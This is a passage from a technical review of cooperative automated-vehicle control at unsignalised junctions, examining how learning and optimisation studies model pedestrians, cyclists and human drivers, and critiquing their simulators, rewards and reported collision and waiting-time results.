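A safety filter such as BH-CBF relies on every vehicle to share its route and brake when necessary. Pedestrians don't share their routes, and a controller can't make them stop. Their waiting time also matters when judging results, because a junction can move cars quickly and without collisions by making people on foot wait.

### Absent, scripted or learning

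Most studies of cooperative driving leave pedestrians out. In *Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy receives the number of vehicles queuing in each direction, their average waiting time and whether vehicles from that direction occupy the junction. None of these inputs reflects a person waiting at the kerb. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) describes the traffic at its junction as vehicles from four directions that turn left, turn right or go straight on. The tests of SIGN-MAPPO, MAPS and COIN used only vehicles, and the planners developed in Ulm also exclude pedestrians.

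Other researchers add scripted pedestrians. Yu and colleagues' roadside system controls up to three cars among up to three pedestrians. In *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network*, Mokhtari and Wagner (2021) trained a single car to turn left through a crowd.

Two recent studies train the pedestrians as well as the car. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty* (Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues, 2026) trained 12 pedestrians together with one car. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained one car and one pedestrian to imitate recorded near misses.

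| Study | Cars that learn | Pedestrians | How the pedestrians behave | Separate results for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS, COIN, SIGN-MAPPO | Several | None | – | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 to 3 | Up to 3 | Cross the road as programmed | None |
| Mokhtari and Wagner | 1 | 5 to 30 at the start, 5 more every ten seconds | Walk to random points at random speeds | Collisions and distance to the nearest person |
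| Aryan and colleagues | 1 | 12 | Learn when to go or wait; some jaywalk at random | Collisions with jaywalkers and with crosswalk users |
| Pu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | Learns to evade the car as recorded people did | Conflict rates and yielding |

None of these studies places several cooperating cars among pedestrians who learn.

### Cars among scripted walkers

Yu and colleagues give each car's policy three facts about pedestrians: whether one is nearby, how far away and at what angle. The policy also receives the speeds of nearby vehicles, but the paper lists no walking speed. A pedestrian standing still and one stepping out from the same spot could therefore produce the same input until the second has moved. The reward penalises coming too close to vehicles or pedestrians.

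With three controlled cars, at most 0.02% of episodes ended in a collision with a pedestrian, since that was the rate of failures of all kinds. But many episodes may have contained no encounter between a car and a pedestrian. The cars crossed in about 5.3 seconds on average, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7.4 metres in that time. Someone who starts on the pavement a few metres from the kerb may never get in a car's way. If only one episode in ten had an encounter, the upper limit would be 0.2% per encounter. A count of encounters or a separate count of pedestrian collisions would settle this.

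In the tests by Mokhtari and Wagner, the car was almost certain to encounter pedestrians. It had 45 seconds to turn left at a junction in CARLA, with no other vehicles present. The policy received three grids of 25-centimetre cells, covering an area 20 metres long and 15 metres wide, mostly ahead of the car. One grid marked occupied cells, and the other two gave each person's speed and heading relative to the car. The input stays the same size however many people there are, so a bigger crowd adds little computing time. The car chose between full braking, slowing down and two levels of acceleration.

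One study compared three versions of deep Q-learning with CARLA's own rule-based driver. The best version replayed surprising experiences more often during training. The study tested each method in 250 episodes at the three-arm junction used for training and 250 at an unfamiliar four-arm junction. An episode counted as successful if it had no collision, speeding or timeout.

| Method | Without collision, training junction | Successful, training junction | Without collision, new junction | Successful, new junction |
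|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's rules | 38% | 38% | 35% | 35% |
| Basic deep Q-learning | 99% | 82% | 99% | 85% |
| Best version | 100% | 93% | 100% | 94% |

The learned car was as safe at the new junction, a better transfer result than in most studies with vehicles. However, the rule-based driver is a weak baseline because it hits someone in 62% of episodes, so beating it is little evidence of how the learned policy would compare with a competent driver. The learned car was also slow, taking about 30 seconds to turn, because it had learned to brake and let people pass. It had perfect information about everyone in the grid. Mokhtari and Wagner list an earlier learned driver in CARLA that faced possible jaywalkers and avoided collisions in only 70% of episodes.

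### Training pedestrians together with a car

Aryan and colleagues wanted pedestrians whose behaviour the car could not fully predict. Their map measures 120 by 120 metres and contains a four-way junction, a T-junction and six crosswalks. Twelve pedestrians walk along precomputed shortest routes at 1 to 2 m/s. All 12 share a learned policy that controls only whether they go or wait.

When a pedestrian goes, chance determines whether he or she uses the crosswalk:

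P(jaywalk | go) = 0.25τ

The trait τ is a number between 0 and 1, drawn for each pedestrian at the start of an episode. The car never observes it, although the central critic does during training. The average pedestrian, with a τ of 0.5, jaywalks 12.5% of the time, and the boldest does so 25% of the time. The paper reports that jaywalking rose from 3.2% among pedestrians in the lowest quarter of the trait to 21.6% among those in the highest. The formula gives 3.1% and 21.9%, so the reported rates are a check on the program and not a finding about people.

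The car controls its steering and acceleration, with a top speed of 30 km/h. It earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 50 for hitting someone. It also loses points for speeding near jaywalkers and occupied crosswalks, and earns none for standing still. Pedestrians earn 2 points per metre of progress and lose 25 in a collision. The car and pedestrians both learn by MAPPO, with one critic that predicts an equal blend of the car's reward and the pedestrians' average reward.

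In 500 test episodes, the car trained together with pedestrians reached its goal 78% of the time and hit someone 14% of the time. A car trained alone, among scripted pedestrians who never wait, reached its goal 65% of the time and hit someone 20% of the time. The best rule-based car, which drove at full throttle towards the goal, reached it in 35% of episodes and collided in 33%. Adding a rule to brake for people ahead made that car slightly worse (33% and 35%), apparently because it could not steer around anyone. As in the crowd experiment, the rule-based drivers were too crude to show how well a well-designed rule-based driver would do.

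### Who made the difference, the car or the pedestrians?

The 20% and 14% results come from tests that differ in both the car and the pedestrians. Aryan and colleagues also tested each car with each kind of pedestrian, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Each episode ends in a goal, a collision or a timeout, so the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Car | Pedestrians | Goal | Collision | Timeout |
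|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | Always go | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Trained alone | Trained with the other car | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Always go | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Trained with pedestrians | Trained with this car | 78% | 14% | 8% |

The car that had trained alone had a collision rate of 20%, which fell to 16% when it was given better-behaved pedestrians, although the car drove exactly as before. It reached its goal no more often, so on balance the avoided collisions became timeouts. Replacing the car as well lowered the collision rate by another 2 points, to 14%. If the car is replaced first, the new car accounts for 4 points and the new pedestrians for 2. The pedestrians therefore produced between one third and two thirds of the improvement, depending on the order.

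When the other car meets the trained pedestrians, the paper's table shows that joint training reduces collisions from 16% to 14%, a relative fall of 12.5% rather than the 30% the paper states. That difference is ten episodes in 500 and could be chance. The better-supported gain is in goals reached, which rose by 11 points among pedestrians who always go, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for that result either. At the speed the paper gives, one run of 655 million steps takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics card, so repeating it would take little time.

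Aryan and colleagues describe the pedestrians' waiting as emergent cooperation, but the pedestrians are directly rewarded for it. A pedestrian near a fast-approaching car gets a bonus of 0.3 points for waiting, the same as for each 0.1-second step of walking at 1.5 m/s. If the bonus applies at every step, a pedestrian loses nothing by standing still and can still collect the points for walking later. Real people also wait for fast cars, so the behaviour is plausible. It is unknown how much the pedestrians would wait without the bonus, or how long they waited with it, because the paper gives results only for the car.

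The simulator has two peculiarities that could affect all the collision rates. It registers a collision when the centres of the car and a pedestrian are less than 1.5 metres apart. A car with the paper's wheelbase of 2.5 metres is roughly 4 metres long, so the simulator doesn't count a person touching the front bumper, about 2 metres from the centre, but does count someone standing half a metre from the door or walking into the side of a stationary car. The simulator also puts a car that leaves the road back at the edge and cuts its speed to 30% of what it was. At top speed, the car loses almost 6 m/s in a tenth of a second, about ten times what brakes can do. A policy could learn to use the edge of the road as an emergency brake, though a penalty for leaving the lane discourages this.

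### Does jaywalking explain the collisions?

Jaywalkers accounted for 13% of crossings and 62% of collisions, which makes jaywalking about 11 times as dangerous per crossing as using a crosswalk. This also suggests that most collisions would disappear without jaywalking. Aryan and colleagues came close to testing this by changing the multiplier in the formula.

| Crossings that are jaywalks | Goal | Collision |
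|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 15% |
| 5% | 77% | 15% |
| 13% | 76% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 18% |
| 50% | 64% | 28% |

Without jaywalking, the car still hit someone in 15% of episodes. If the 62% reflected the effect of jaywalking, removing it should have cut the rate from 16% to about 7%, even allowing for the extra people at the crosswalks. One possible explanation is that the two figures come from different pedestrians. The 16% for normal jaywalking matches the result for pedestrians who always go, so this experiment may have used them, while the 62% may come from the pedestrians who had learned to wait. Sending everyone to six crosswalks could also make those crossings more dangerous. And an episode that would have ended when the car hit a jaywalker now continues, so it can end in another collision.

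The paper attributes its 14% collision rate to deliberately adversarial jaywalking, but the car collided about as often when all the pedestrians crossed where expected, so the hidden trait is not the main cause of the collisions.

The paper's measure of surprise has a similar weakness. Within 3 metres of a jaywalker, the car drove at 8.08 m/s on average, close to its top speed, against 5.43 m/s near people on crosswalks. Aryan and colleagues take the gap of 2.65 m/s as evidence that the car had not anticipated the jaywalkers. But cars drive faster between junctions than at crosswalks anyway, and the reward teaches this car to slow down at occupied crosswalks. Measuring surprise would require comparing the car's speed at the same place with and without a jaywalker. The reaction time is better evidence. On average, the car started braking 3.38 seconds after a jaywalker entered the road, by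 which time someone walking at 1.5 m/s has gone 5 metres, though some of those jaywalkers were probably too far away to require braking sooner.

The experiment has only one car, so it tests cooperation between a vehicle and people, not between vehicles. Several cars would add new situations, such as a car that stops for a pedestrian on a two-lane approach and hides that person from a car in the next lane. Connected cars could warn each other, which is one of the clearest ways cooperation might protect pedestrians. The roadside system could test this, since it drives up to three cars with a shared view.

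### Learning from recorded near misses

Pu and colleagues based their pedestrian on data instead of a reward for waiting. They took 336 encounters, about 16 minutes in total, from drone recordings. In each, a car and a pedestrian came within 5 seconds of colliding, allowing for the car's curved path. The car and pedestrian agents first learned to reproduce the recorded changes of speed and direction, using critics that take both agents' actions as input, as in MADDPG. The agents then continued training in CARLA, where they took over from the simulator's own software whenever a collision was less than 5 seconds away.

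The predicted paths deviated from the recorded ones by 7 centimetres on average. Human judges could not distinguish the generated evasive movements from real ones. The simulated pedestrians yielded more often when the car was closer or faster, as observed in real traffic. The team used the model to generate 198,157 encounters at two locations, with four crossing directions at each.

These encounters are meant for testing automated cars, and the car in them imitates human drivers. A cooperative driving policy could train against the pedestrian model, without rewarding simulated pedestrians for behaving well. But the model is based on only 336 encounters between one person and one car, so it includes no data on how pedestrians respond when a second car approaches from the other side.

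### How long a pedestrian waits when nobody yields

A collision rate doesn't measure how long pedestrians wait to cross at a junction without lights. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross a road 7 metres wide. This takes just under 6 seconds at 1.2 m/s, the walking speed in German signal guidelines according to *Optimization-Based Intersection Control for Connected Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues, 2024). With a small margin, the pedestrian needs a gap of t = 7 seconds. Vehicles pass at random at an average rate of q per second, counting both directions, and none yields.

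A gap is long enough with probability e^(−qt), so the pedestrian lets e^(qt) − 1 shorter gaps go by on average. Multiplying this number by the average length of those gaps gives the mean wait:

W = (e^(qt) − qt − 1) / q

At 900 vehicles an hour, q is 0.25 per second. On average, a pedestrian rejects 4.75 gaps of 2.5 seconds each and waits 12 seconds. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, the average wait is 57 seconds. Doubling the traffic makes the wait almost five times as long because long gaps become rarer. Only 3% of pedestrians can cross without waiting at the higher flow, compared with 17% at the lower flow.

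| Gap the pedestrian needs | 900 vehicles an hour | 1,800 vehicles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds (walking at 1.2 m/s) | 12 s | 57 s |
| 10 seconds (walking at 0.8 m/s) | 35 s | 285 s |

Pedestrians wait 20 seconds on average, and at most a minute, at a traffic light that gives them 30 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, however heavy the traffic is. Removing the light would help them at 900 vehicles an hour but harm them at 1,800.

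If 200 people an hour use the crossing and each waits an extra 37 seconds, the added waiting totals about two hours. That would cancel a saving of 4 seconds for each of the 1,800 vehicles, if each carries one person. The change would still appear as an improvement in a study that reports only vehicle delay.

Assuming random arrivals may also overstate the gaps available to pedestrians in coordinated traffic. If a controller spaced the 900 vehicles evenly, one would pass every 4 seconds and no gap would reach 7 seconds. If it sent them through in groups, as the scheduler of Gunarathna and colleagues tends to do, the gaps between groups would be longer than random ones. How a controller orders and spaces cars therefore affects pedestrians even when its design doesn't account for them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-based analysis of autonomous intersection management with pedestrians*,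 point out that such controllers often leave small gaps to reduce vehicle delay, making it hard for pedestrians to find a safe one.

The assumption that no driver yields is also harsh. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a street with seven crosswalks between junctions, where drivers must yield under the US model traffic code. It compares this with crosswalk lights timed by a learned policy. Under the learned lights, pedestrians waited about as long as they did where drivers had to yield, or slightly less, and vehicles waited about 20% less at higher demand. Yielding protects pedestrians from the long waits in the formula, but on a busy street it makes vehicles wait longer than the learned lights do. Designers of cooperative cars have to choose how to divide the time between pedestrians and vehicles, and build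 that choice into the reward.

### Giving pedestrians a turn

Work on intersection management that doesn't use learning has gone further in handling pedestrians. Niels and colleagues explain that a traffic light lets pedestrians cross alongside parallel traffic without separate planning. Reservation systems grant passage to one vehicle at a time, so pedestrians have no green phase to join unless someone requests time for them. The paper lists only five earlier approaches that include pedestrians, starting with Dresner and Stone's 2008 combination of reservations with fixed-time signals.

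Their own system keeps pedestrian signals but removes the lights for cars. Sensors detect a person at the crosswalk and request a green phase. Every 3 seconds, a central computer schedules the arriving cars and the requested phases together so as to minimise

Σ (weight × delay)

over all cars and pedestrians, with a limit of 42 seconds on any pedestrian's wait. The green lasts 5.4 seconds, which is only long enough to start walking. Cars then stay away until someone walking at 0.8 m/s has had time to finish.

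Who goes first depends on the weights. With equal weights, making one pedestrian wait another 20 seconds adds 20 penalty points, while holding up eight cars for 5 seconds each adds 40, so the pedestrian waits. If three people are at the kerb, their wait adds 60 and the cars give way. A lone pedestrian in heavy traffic thus depends mostly on the 42-second limit. In the simulations, the limit took effect more often as vehicle traffic grew.

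Niels and colleagues simulated up to 2,800 vehicles an hour. Vehicle delays were well below those at a traffic light that responds to demand, and pedestrians waited about as long as at the light. When each pedestrian counted five times as much as a car, both groups did better than at the light at every level of demand. Doubling the pedestrian green to 10.8 seconds did not shorten the average wait, because longer phases delayed cars more, so the computer scheduled fewer phases.

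The comparison has limits. Each pedestrian crossed only one arm of the junction, so the results leave out people who have to wait at two crossings in a row. The traffic light performed poorly because left-turning cars on the small junction blocked those behind them.

In *Optimization-Based Autonomous Intersection Management*, Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues (2024) simulated a real junction in Munich in the morning peak, with cars, trucks, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, and compared their system with a replica of the signal control in use there. Delays for cars, trucks and buses were more than 70% lower with their system, while pedestrians and cyclists waited about as long under both. Pedestrians could wait at most 40 seconds and cyclists 10. The researchers note that other weights would give pedestrians a better result.

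Chen and colleagues use queue lengths instead of delays to decide which crosswalks and vehicle movements to activate. Vehicles may continue if their paths avoid an active crosswalk. In the simulations, reducing delay for pedestrians increased it for vehicles, and vice versa. Each pedestrian waited less when more people wanted to cross, because everyone at a crosswalk goes at once. When the controller used estimates of the pedestrian queues that were too low, pedestrians waited longer and vehicles waited less than when it used the true numbers. Such errors will usually favour cars, because cars report their presence by radio and pedestrians don't.

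*Autonomous intersection management with pedestrians crossing* (2022) replaces the crosswalk with automated shuttles that carry people across the junction, which the controller can schedule like any other vehicle. This makes pedestrians predictable, but they have to wait for a shuttle to take them across the street.

These systems serve pedestrians who wait for their turn. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, consider pedestrians who walk out unexpectedly. They found no earlier work on this case at junctions without lights. When a car's sensors detect the pedestrian, the car switches to an emergency mode, in which a barrier condition keeps it out of a forbidden area around the pedestrian. The size of the area depends on the car's speed, the distance between them, and the pedestrian's speed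 and direction. All the other cars then replan, because a car that brakes or swerves invalidates the schedule for the rest. The proofs assume that messages arrive without noticeable delay.

A learned controller could adopt the same objective as these planners by subtracting weighted pedestrian waiting time from the reward and capping the longest wait. The learned policy for crosswalk lights already divides time between pedestrians and vehicles, though it controls signals, not cars. *Adaptive Road Configurations for Improved Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions using Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that divide the street's space instead, widening or narrowing the pavements at intervals such as half an hour. This may give pedestrians more room, but it doesn't determine who goes first at a crossing.

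### People and situations the models leave out

Simulated pedestrians are mostly healthy adults walking alone. Niels and colleagues chose 0.8 m/s for their clearance time because it is just below the tenth percentile of walking speeds measured in the field. Nearly one person in ten therefore walks more slowly than that. In the simulation by Aryan and colleagues, nobody walks slower than 1 m/s, which excludes at least that tenth. According to the formula, a pedestrian who needs a 10-second gap waits three times as long as one who needs a 7-second gap at 900 vehicles an hour, and five times as long at 1,800. An average wait for all pedestrians would hide this difference. Mokhtari and Wagner do include speeds down to 0.2 m/s, but they don't report results separately by speed.

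None of the models in the first table has a category for children, wheelchair users or blind people, who differ from other pedestrians in more than speed. A blind person cannot see that a car has slowed down to let people cross, and a small child is harder to detect and may run. Adding these groups would require new pedestrian behaviour and, for detection, a simulator that models what sensors miss.

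The studies also omit groups. In Aryan and colleagues' study, each of the 12 pedestrians decides separately whether to jaywalk. When friends or a school class cross together, one person's decision leads the others to follow, so a car that has let the first one pass may face five more. Groups therefore concentrate danger that independent pedestrians would spread evenly over time.

The simulated pedestrians don't hesitate, because a policy that can only go or wait has no way to turn back. Pu and colleagues stress that real pedestrians who notice a threat sometimes retreat to the kerb, which leaves post-encroachment time undefined. A car that predicts steady walking could steer behind a pedestrian just as they step back.

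Cars need to be cautious where pedestrians may be hidden, even before anyone is visible. Suppose a person walks out from behind a parked van and reaches the car's path one second after becoming visible. The car starts braking after 179 milliseconds, the delay measured for the roadside system, and slows at 6 m/s². At 30 km/h it stops within 7.3 metres and has 8.3 metres available. At 50 km/h it needs 18.6 metres and has 13.9, so it can avoid a collision only by slowing down before the person appears. A policy can't learn to do this from a simulator that shows it everyone in range. Mokhtari and Wagner assume such full visibility, and the ready-made bird's-eye view used by Yu and colleagues largely provides it. A roadside sensor might detect a person behind the van, but none of these tests measured the benefit for pedestrians.

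Cyclists are as vulnerable as pedestrians but nearly as fast as slow cars. The learned drivers in the first table never encounter them. The system in the Munich study detects cyclists at the previous junction and estimates when they will arrive. Depending on demand, between 64% and 75% rode through on green, compared with about 49% under the existing signals. *Towards Mode-Balanced Intersection Control* (Siffels, Önür and Dabiri, 2026) plans traffic signals, automated cars and speed advice for cyclists together. Travel times fell by 13.6% for the cars and 12.3% for cyclists compared with fixed signals and optimised car speeds. The advice itself cut cyclists' waiting by about 80%, but cyclists who wait less don't necessarily arrive earlier, as with cars that roll towards a red light. Both systems need a central planner and signals, so they don't show how a car should behave towards a cyclist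 at an intersection without either.

Of the factors the studies omit, how people will respond to the cars is the hardest to predict. Niels and colleagues note that long waits already make pedestrians less likely to obey a signal, but in the simulation by Aryan and colleagues, the chance of jaywalking doesn't depend on waiting time or traffic. A junction that saves time for cars by making pedestrians wait could therefore lead to more jaywalking, the type of crossing its cars handle worst.

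*A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) reports that pedestrians often take advantage of an overly conservative car or become confused by it. To study such reactions on real streets, one team disguised the driver as a car seat so the car looked empty. Pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop have little reason to wait, so a busy crossing could block the road for long periods. Training simulated pedestrians along with the car models this mutual adjustment, but only until training ends. The car's policy is then fixed while the people around it keep learning, which makes the environment non-stationary again.

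## Mixed traffic and tests on real roads

Human drivers, like pedestrians, don't tell a controller where they are going, and it can't make them wait. Yan, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning*, expect that it might take decades before all traffic is automated, and until then cooperative cars will have to share the road with human drivers.

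### What human drivers change

A planner has to infer a human driver's route from the car's movement. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches*, Klimke, Mertens and colleagues (2024) assume that it can't rely on the car's indicator lights. Their planners treat a human-driven car as a possible conflict for every lane it could cross or join.

The planner also can't make a human driver give up priority, so a manoeuvre that reverses the order of two cars needs both to be automated. If automated cars make up a share p of the traffic and are spread at random, both cars are automated in p² of all pairs, which is 25% when half the cars are automated, 16% at 40% and 1% at 10%. Other vehicles prevent some of the remaining manoeuvres. For example, an automated car on the main road can slow down to let another out of the side road, but this achieves little if a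 human driver is first in the side-road queue and doesn't take the gap.

Human drivers can receive instructions if their cars have a radio and a display. Wang, Yue and Abdel-Aty (2022) studied this with people in linked driving simulators in *Investigating the Effects of Cooperative Driving for CAVs in Different Driving Scenarios*. Their coordination method did not use reinforcement learning. At a junction without lights, it cut travel time by up to 73.7% when all cars were automated and by up to 53.8% when only some of the human-driven cars were connected. Drivers followed small speed changes more precisely with a graphic display than with the other displays.

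### Models of human drivers

Policies train among simulated drivers, so the driver model determines what they learn about people. Many studies use the intelligent driver model (IDM), which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the speed the driver would like to reach and s\* the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in on the one ahead. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and its driver would like to go at 14 m/s and keep a gap of 17 metres. When the actual gap is 34 metres, the car accelerates at about half its maximum, and when it is 17 metres, the car brakes gently. The formula describes how drivers follow each other, but not whether a driver waiting at a side road will enter a gap, so junction studies need a separate rule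 for that.

In *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, Mertens and Buchholz trained two small networks. One predicts whether a driver will take a gap and was trained on drone recordings. The other predicts acceleration and was trained first by reinforcement learning, then to imitate the recordings. The combined model predicted the correct crossing order in 84.4% of scenes at intersections and 77.8% at roundabouts. Its typical position error after ten seconds was 16.5 metres at intersections, hardly better than the 17.5 metres with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), but at roundabouts it was 20.9 metres, compared with 30.5 with the IDM. The model is accurate enough to compare plans, but an error of 16.5 metres is about two seconds of driving at 8 m/s, which is too large to guarantee a one-second gap between two cars.

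### A graph of possible conflicts

Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023), in *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic Using Reinforcement Learning*, extended their 2022 planner to traffic with human drivers. A server represents the traffic as a graph. Each vehicle is a node described by its position along the lane, its speed, its acceleration and whether the server can control it. An edge joins two vehicles if they share a lane or their paths may cross, and records the distance between them, the direction from one to the other and which has priority.

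A human-driven car gets an edge to every automated car it might conflict with, even if two of those conflicts could not both happen. This makes the planner more cautious. Once the human-driven car has crossed a quarter of the junction, the researchers assume its turn is recognisable and remove the edges that no longer apply. Two human-driven cars never share an edge, because the planner can't control either of them.

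The network passes information along the edges in three rounds, so a car's final representation also reflects vehicles that affect it only indirectly. It then outputs one joint action containing an acceleration for every automated car. All nodes share the same weights, so the network can handle any number of vehicles. Edges between two automated cars have different weights from edges between an automated car and a human-driven one, because the planner can coordinate automated cars but has to work around human drivers.

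The server makes all the decisions, both during training and afterwards. Klimke and colleagues argue that independent agents would have to communicate through their behaviour, which makes little sense when the cars have a radio link. The planner's later road test is therefore evidence about central planning rather than about cars that each decide for themselves.

The reward counts the speed of human-driven cars as much as that of automated ones. In mixed traffic, this had the unwanted effect that automated cars stopped far from the junction, leaving it empty for human drivers to cross. The researchers therefore added a penalty for the leading car in a lane if it stands still, equal to 0.01 times its distance in metres from the stop line. A leading car stopped 40 metres away loses 0.4 points per step.

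They also added measurement errors based on recordings from a test car in Ulm. Each position error is 0.968 times the previous one plus a new random part with a variance of 0.014 m². The errors therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.014 / (1 − 0.968²)), or 0.47 metres, and at ten measurements a second they take about three seconds to fade. A car can appear half a metre too far forward during much of its approach, and averaging a few measurements would not correct this.

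| Collision rate | Learned planner | Closest car first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements | 0.083% | 0.028% |
| Measurements with errors | 0.091% | 0.376% |

The learned planner's collision rate was three times the simple rule's with exact measurements, but only a quarter of it with realistic errors. Testing with exact measurements alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice of method for a real junction.

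### From accelerations to time windows

On the road, the server sends the cars time windows instead of these accelerations. To calculate the windows, it runs a built-in simulation that starts from the current traffic, with the policy driving the simulated cars, and records when each would enter and leave the conflict zone. If car A leaves the zone after six seconds in the simulation, the server instructs A to leave by then and car B not to enter earlier. Each car plans its own speed to fit its window and checks whether it can do so safely. In Mertens and Buchholz's system, one car's refusal cancels the manoeuvre for all of them. Human drivers receive no messages. The server makes a new plan every two seconds.

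The optimising planner sends the same kind of time windows but finds them by search. It considers lists of priorities between automated cars, such as "A before B", and discards any that depend on what a human driver will do. For each remaining list it predicts the next 15 seconds and calculates

E = Σ ∫ (vᵢ / v_max,ᵢ) dt − 1 s × (number of priorities)

where vᵢ is a car's speed and v_max,ᵢ its speed limit. A car that drives at half the limit for six seconds contributes 3 seconds to E instead of 6. An additional priority is worth imposing only if it saves all the cars together more than one second, measured in this way.

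### How the gain depends on the share of automated cars

Mertens and Buchholz tested a newer version of the optimiser in simulations of 13 real sites, including seven roundabouts, with up to ten vehicles at a time. The table gives the average waiting time per vehicle, calculated from their relative figures.

| Method | 40% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 4.6 s | 5.1 s |
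| Automated cars learn which others won't cross their path | 4.3 s | 3.9 s |
| First come, first served among automated cars | 4.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Optimiser | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |

The optimiser saved 0.6 seconds when 40% of cars were automated and 3.3 seconds when all were. That is a ratio of 5.5, close to the 6.25 (1/0.4²) expected if gains depend on pairs of automated cars. At 40%, about half of the saving came from information about routes, without any change to the crossing order, and the optimiser was hardly better than first come, first served. A better planner therefore makes little difference until most cars are automated.

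Yan and colleagues found much larger gains at low shares of automated cars. Their central controller, trained with PPO, can stop automated cars on the main road of a T-junction to let side-road traffic out. They compared it in SUMO simulations with ordinary priority signs and a learned traffic light. The table shows the percentage of vehicles that got across within the hour.

| Control | 1,000 to 2,000 vehicles an hour | 2,000 to 3,000 vehicles an hour |
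|---|---|---|
| Priority signs | 91.1% | 59.8% |
| 10% automated cars | 97.7% | 74.6% |
| 30% automated cars | 98.6% | 82.1% |
| 50% automated cars | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| 90% automated cars | 99.2% | 91.9% |
| Learned traffic light | 98.5% | 77.9% |

These results probably differ from the optimiser's largely because of which cars have to cooperate. Here only the car that gives up its priority needs to be automated, and when it stops, it also holds back the cars behind it. On a main road with 1,200 cars an hour, one such car arrives every 30 seconds on average if 10% of them are automated. The planners in Ulm, by contrast, reject any manoeuvre that works only if a human driver takes the gap.

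The results of Yan and colleagues therefore depend on human drivers noticing the gap and using it promptly. SUMO's simulated drivers do this, but a real driver may hesitate when a car with priority stops for no visible reason, and the driver behind that car may not expect it to stop. The benefit is also uneven. With 10% automated cars and medium traffic, the median travel time from the side road fell by 61%, but the automated cars on the main road took about 13 seconds longer on average.

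A controller trained for one share of automated cars can perform badly at another. In medium traffic with 10% automated cars, the average travel time was 63 seconds under a controller trained for that share and 131 seconds under one trained for 90%. The controller trained for 50% also did well at higher shares, possibly because its training included more varied traffic. Since the share of automated cars on real roads will change over the years, a deployed controller would need either retraining or initial training on a broad mix of shares.

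### Robot vehicles as traffic lights

Weizi Li's group uses the same blocking effect at larger junctions, but each automated car decides for itself. *Learning to control and coordinate mixed traffic through robot vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates real junctions in Colorado Springs with their traffic lights switched off. Within 30 metres of the junction, each automated car chooses Stop or Go based on queue lengths, waiting times and the positions of vehicles inside the junction. A separate rule keeps the car out of the junction if its path is occupied and settles competing Go decisions. The table compares average waiting times with those under the city's own signal programme.

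| Junction | 50% robot vehicles | 60% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 15% longer | No change | 26% shorter | 33% shorter | 42% shorter |
| II | 42% shorter | 49% shorter | 49% shorter | 52% shorter | 53% shorter |
| III | 41% longer | 3% longer | 3% shorter | 13% shorter | 22% shorter |
| IV | 16% longer | 8% shorter | 10% shorter | 44% shorter | 67% shorter |

With half the traffic automated, vehicles waited longer than under the traffic lights at three of the four junctions. Wang and colleagues also report that 5% robot vehicles are enough to prevent congestion at junction I with 700 vehicles an hour. They define congestion as an average speed below 1 m/s. They compare this result with a junction that has neither lights nor robot vehicles, where congestion began at 200 vehicles an hour. The 5% result is relevant to a power cut, which they also simulated, but not to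 whether a city should remove working lights.

*Large-Scale Mixed-Traffic and Intersection Control using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to a network of 14 junctions, some with lights and some controlled by robot vehicles. With 80% robot vehicles and eight junctions without lights, the average wait fell from 6.17 to 5.09 seconds. With 50% robot vehicles, it was 7.92 seconds when six junctions had no lights, 6.11 when eight had none and 7.02 when ten had none. For eight junctions, the wait was higher at 50% and 70% robot vehicles than at 40%, 60% and 80%, so it did not fall steadily as the share rose. Some of this variation may come from differences between training runs.

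*Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) reports collision rates in a 14-junction network. With 80% robot vehicles, 0.60% of vehicles collided when robot vehicles controlled 12 junctions, and 1.06% when they controlled four. With 20% robot vehicles, the rates were 1.58% and 3.14%. Fan concludes that junctions controlled by robot vehicles are safer than those with traffic lights.

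These collision rates are too high to support a conclusion about real junctions. At 3.14%, about 250 of the 7,897 vehicles were in a collision within 17 minutes, even though ten of the 14 junctions had working traffic lights. The simulated drivers or SUMO's settings evidently produce collisions that real traffic doesn't, and the robot vehicles may simply have avoided some of these. Wang and colleagues, who also used SUMO, assumed that its collision avoidance would prevent every crash.

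### The Ulm-Lehr simulations

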